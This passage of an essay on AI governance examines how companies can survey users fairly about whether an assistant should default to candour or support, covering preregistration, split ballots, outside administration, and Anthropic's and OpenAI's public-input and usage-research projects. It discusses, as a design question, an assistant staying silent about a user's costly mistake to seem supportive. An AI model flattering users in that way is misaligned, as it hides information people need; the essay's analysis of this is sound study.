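The argument continued for decades. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly" and that governments should give such surveys no weight. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied that he had reviewed the evidence selectively. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP funded another critical book. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, says one of its chapters seems to cherry-pick, because it compares only 4 of the 44 versions of an earlier survey. Whitehead discloses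 that he had worked on a survey for Florida's case against BP.

Many of the researchers on both sides had worked for a party to a lawsuit, and some of them disagreed about whether respondents had any stable values to report. Rules about wording and publication cannot settle whether an assistant's users have stable values either, but they can limit how much the company's interests affect the survey result.

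### Six safeguards

An operator can register its questions, sample, analysis and decision rule with an outside body before it collects any answers. If it must also register trial runs, it can't try 20 wordings and report only the most favourable one. Some evidence that registration works comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), in which Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. A significant benefit was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, and in 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other practices changed too, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

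A company can still register a slanted question or a threshold it knows it will never reach. It can also ignore its own plan, as Facebook did when it accepted the 2009 vote despite a turnout far below 30%. Registration would at least let outsiders see that the company had changed the rule.

Routine split ballots stop an operator from presenting the result of one wording as the opinion of its users. If the operator has to publish that 78% choose candour under one wording and 54% under the other, readers can see how much the answer depends on the question. But when one team writes both wordings, it may leave the same thing out of each. For example, neither "Would you like a supportive assistant?" nor "Would you like an encouraging assistant?" mentions the café owner's savings, and the two questions might get nearly identical answers.

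Having opponents of a feature write one of the wordings makes that less likely. Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke describe a scientific version in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988). Erez had found that people worked less hard for goals they were given than for goals they had helped to set, while Latham had found little difference. The two designed new experiments together, with Locke as mediator, and traced much of the disagreement to the instructions. Erez had only told people their goals, while Latham had also explained the reasons for them.

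An opponent may write an equally slanted question, such as "Should the assistant let you lose your savings without warning you?" Almost everyone would say no, and the difference between the answers to the two wordings would mostly reflect how hard each side had tried to slant its question. Each side therefore needs the right to challenge inaccurate descriptions, and someone independent needs to rule on those challenges. An employee whose manager wants the feature may be a poor choice of opponent, because they may not argue very hard against it.

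Publishing the full questionnaire and all results makes it harder to report "Given these two options, 59% preferred support" as "Most users want a supportive assistant". It also lets critics reanalyse the data, as BP's researchers did with other people's surveys, though critics can be selective too. Publication has to be prompt. Arrow and colleagues praised Alaska's survey report for including its full questionnaire, but noted that neither the report nor the data was yet publicly available. Even prompt publication doesn't help with questions the survey left out.

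If an outside organisation runs the survey, it can contact former customers, keep individual answers from the company and follow the same schedule for everyone. It also spares users the awkwardness of telling the assistant itself that it should change. In Carson and colleagues' study, a secret ballot hardly affected the answers, but people in that study weren't rating their interviewers. An operator could test whether the awkwardness affects answers by having half of its users answer inside the product and half on an outside form.

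The company still pays the outside organisation, which may want to be hired again. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. The contract should therefore give the organisation control of the questions and the right to publish without the company's approval.

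Finally, the company can keep its survey researchers separate from staff whose pay or promotion depends on growth. Researchers who gain nothing from a favorable answer are more likely to notice that "helping" is a loaded word. But both groups report to the same executives, who can ignore the researchers as OpenAI overruled the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. Separation helps more if the researchers can publish their findings and executives have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation.

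### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have also asked people outside their companies to help decide how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on rules for an AI system and propose their own. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a project in which people ranked an AI's replies, and the company used the rankings to look for changes to its Model Spec.

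| | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 Americans | Over 1,000 people living in 19 countries |
| Task | Vote on rules and propose others | Rank four replies to each of 5–20 prompts, and explain the ranking |
| Who set the questions | The organisers wrote the first rules, and participants added most of the others | OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies |
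| What the organisers published | The public's rules and the voting data | The method, the participants' data, and the accepted and rejected proposals |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI, after internal review |
| What changed | A research model trained on the public's rules, and later one principle used to train Claude | The Model Spec |

The public's rules in the 2023 exercise overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public's rules was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic didn't switch its product to the public's rules, but it later added one principle to Claude's training, about respect for disability rights.

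Letting participants write rules makes it harder for a company to keep an inconvenient subject off the list. However, voting to agree or disagree with each rule invites agreement bias, so the same people might approve both candour and unquestioning support. OpenAI's participants had to choose between concrete replies, which avoids that problem, but the results depend on which prompts OpenAI chose. If none of the prompts involved an expensive mistake in a user's plan, the rankings would show little about whether people want to be told about one.

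To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document.

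OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, partly by automatic methods. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The reviewers had good reason not to treat the rankings as binding, because participants judged replies without having to consider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals. They might have ranked a reply highly and still rejected the general rule OpenAI drew from it, so the proposals don't meet the endorsement condition in the working definition of a reflective value.

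OpenAI's announcement describes changes to the Model Spec but doesn't report a test of whether the assistant behaved differently afterwards. Anthropic says its interviews with almost 81,000 people help shape how it builds Claude. Outsiders could check that claim more easily if they could trace particular findings to changes in the model.

### Outside researchers and usage data

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude's users. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers used Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude answers a researcher's question about every conversation. The tool then groups the answers into categories and reports the number of conversations in each.

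The outside researchers chose their research questions, interpreted the results and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The contracts let Anthropic review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

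Anthropic kept the conversations, ran the tool and paid for it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it chose partners it already knew and left out its business customers. Its staff checked every open-ended category before sharing it, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what to release. Anthropic redacted or removed 1.8–3.3% of these categories in each study. These figures exclude one Oxford question, for which Anthropic withheld all the results because it suspected that faulty wording had made them misleading.

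The outside researchers had substantial freedom, but they couldn't read the conversations to check the results they received. They had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could compare the categories with the original text. Some questions that worked on the public chats still produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude's conversations.

Wording is a problem for this method too. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault in every one. Anthropic also warns that the tool may label ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". A researcher looking for evidence against the supportive assistant could find plenty of it this way without meaning to mislead anyone.

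Outside researchers who can read users' conversations still can't tell whether a company's survey was fair, because the records of its questions, discarded drafts and non-respondents are kept separately. The conversations also don't show what users would want on reflection. The Oxford group's early results suggest that people push back when Claude refuses or disagrees. The café owner might argue when the assistant mentions the tax and be grateful the following week, or she might still wish it had waited. To check the survey, the researchers would need the survey records and the right to add their own wording to the next round.

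### Cost, delay and secrecy

Some safeguards have only small drawbacks. If 2,000 users answer one question, the margin of error is about 2 points. If the operator splits them between two wordings, the margin rises to about 3 points for each, but the operator learns whether the wording changes the result by 24 points.

Outside administration and negotiated wordings cost more than split ballots. Arrow and colleagues recommended long personal interviews, but expected them to be worth the expense only for relatively major oil spills. Similarly, an operator could use split ballots routinely and save the more expensive safeguards for surveys it plans to cite in public or use to set a default that could seriously harm people.

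Delay is a stronger objection, since companies change their assistants several times a year. Anthropic began its pilot in February, published the first results in August, and describes the process as slow and demanding. But most of that work concerned the privacy of conversations, which a survey needn't collect. An operator can register a questionnaire in a day. If it needs to launch a feature before a full study is ready, it can make the feature easy to reverse and say that it hasn't yet established what users want.

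A company may reasonably keep a planned feature secret from its competitors. It could deposit the questionnaire with an outside body and publish it when the feature launches, since competitors will see the feature then anyway. It could also redact details that would reveal a security weakness and give its reasons, as Anthropic did in the pilot. But if it cites a survey in public, for example to say that 59% of users prefer support, it should publish the question they answered.

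### When the answer still depends on the question

Even a fair process may leave the operator with candour at 54% under one wording and 78% under another. It still has to choose a default, but it may not need to know the exact share of users who prefer candour. Let p be that share. Let L be the average loss to a user who wanted candour but didn't hear about a mistake, and A the average loss to a user who wanted support but had to hear about one. Support as the default costs pL per user, and candour costs (1 − p)A. Candour is therefore the less costly default if

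p > A / (A + L)

| Loss from unwanted silence (L), compared with unwanted candour (A) | Candour is better if p is above | Better default if p is 54–78% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 10% | Candour |
| Equal | 50% | Candour |
| Half as large | 67% | Unclear |
| A quarter as large | 80% | Support |

The ratios are only examples. A missing tax might belong in the first row and a dull café name in the last, so the operator could set different defaults for different subjects. More study would help most in the third row, where the answer could change the decision. That study should have an end date, because the existing default stays in place until it finishes, and the company may prefer to keep that default.

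An operator could still favour the result it wants by choosing convenient values for A and L. It should publish its estimates and ask about both kinds of loss, including among people who have stopped using the product. The formula also uses only average losses, so a few people losing their savings may barely affect the result when thousands of others are mildly annoyed. To protect those who would be harmed most, the assistant would by default mention serious mistakes that users can still fix, even if only a small minority wanted to hear about them. But candour can also do serious harm. The café owner has twice abandoned a sound project after late-night criticism. The assistant could help her with the name that evening and bring up the tax later, before she signs anything, if it knows when that will be.

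A reversible default helps people it doesn't suit, as long as they know they can change it and switching is equally easy in both directions. But some effects of the default can't be undone. If the café owner switches to candour the day after she signs a five-year lease, she is still bound by the lease.

A settings menu that lets users choose for themselves is another survey question, so it has the same problem. Users may choose differently between "candid" and "supportive" than between "critical" and "helpful", even if the assistant behaves identically under both sets of labels. The operator would do better to show users sample replies, vary the order and test the labels with a split ballot. Many people will never open the menu, so the operator still has to choose a default for them.

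The assistant could ask at the time instead: "I noticed a problem in your figures. Do you want to hear about it now?" This lets the café owner put off the details, but she learns from the question that there is a problem. Someone who wanted an evening without bad news would have to say so before the assistant found any.

When none of this settles the matter, the company can make the decision and take responsibility for it. It might say: "We mention expensive mistakes by default because some people would lose a great deal if we didn't. Between 54% and 78% of users preferred this, depending on how we asked. You can turn it off." People who object to paternalism can still argue that the company shouldn't decide this for them, but they can now argue with its actual reasons. The company also can't claim that its users asked for the default if it turns out to harm people.
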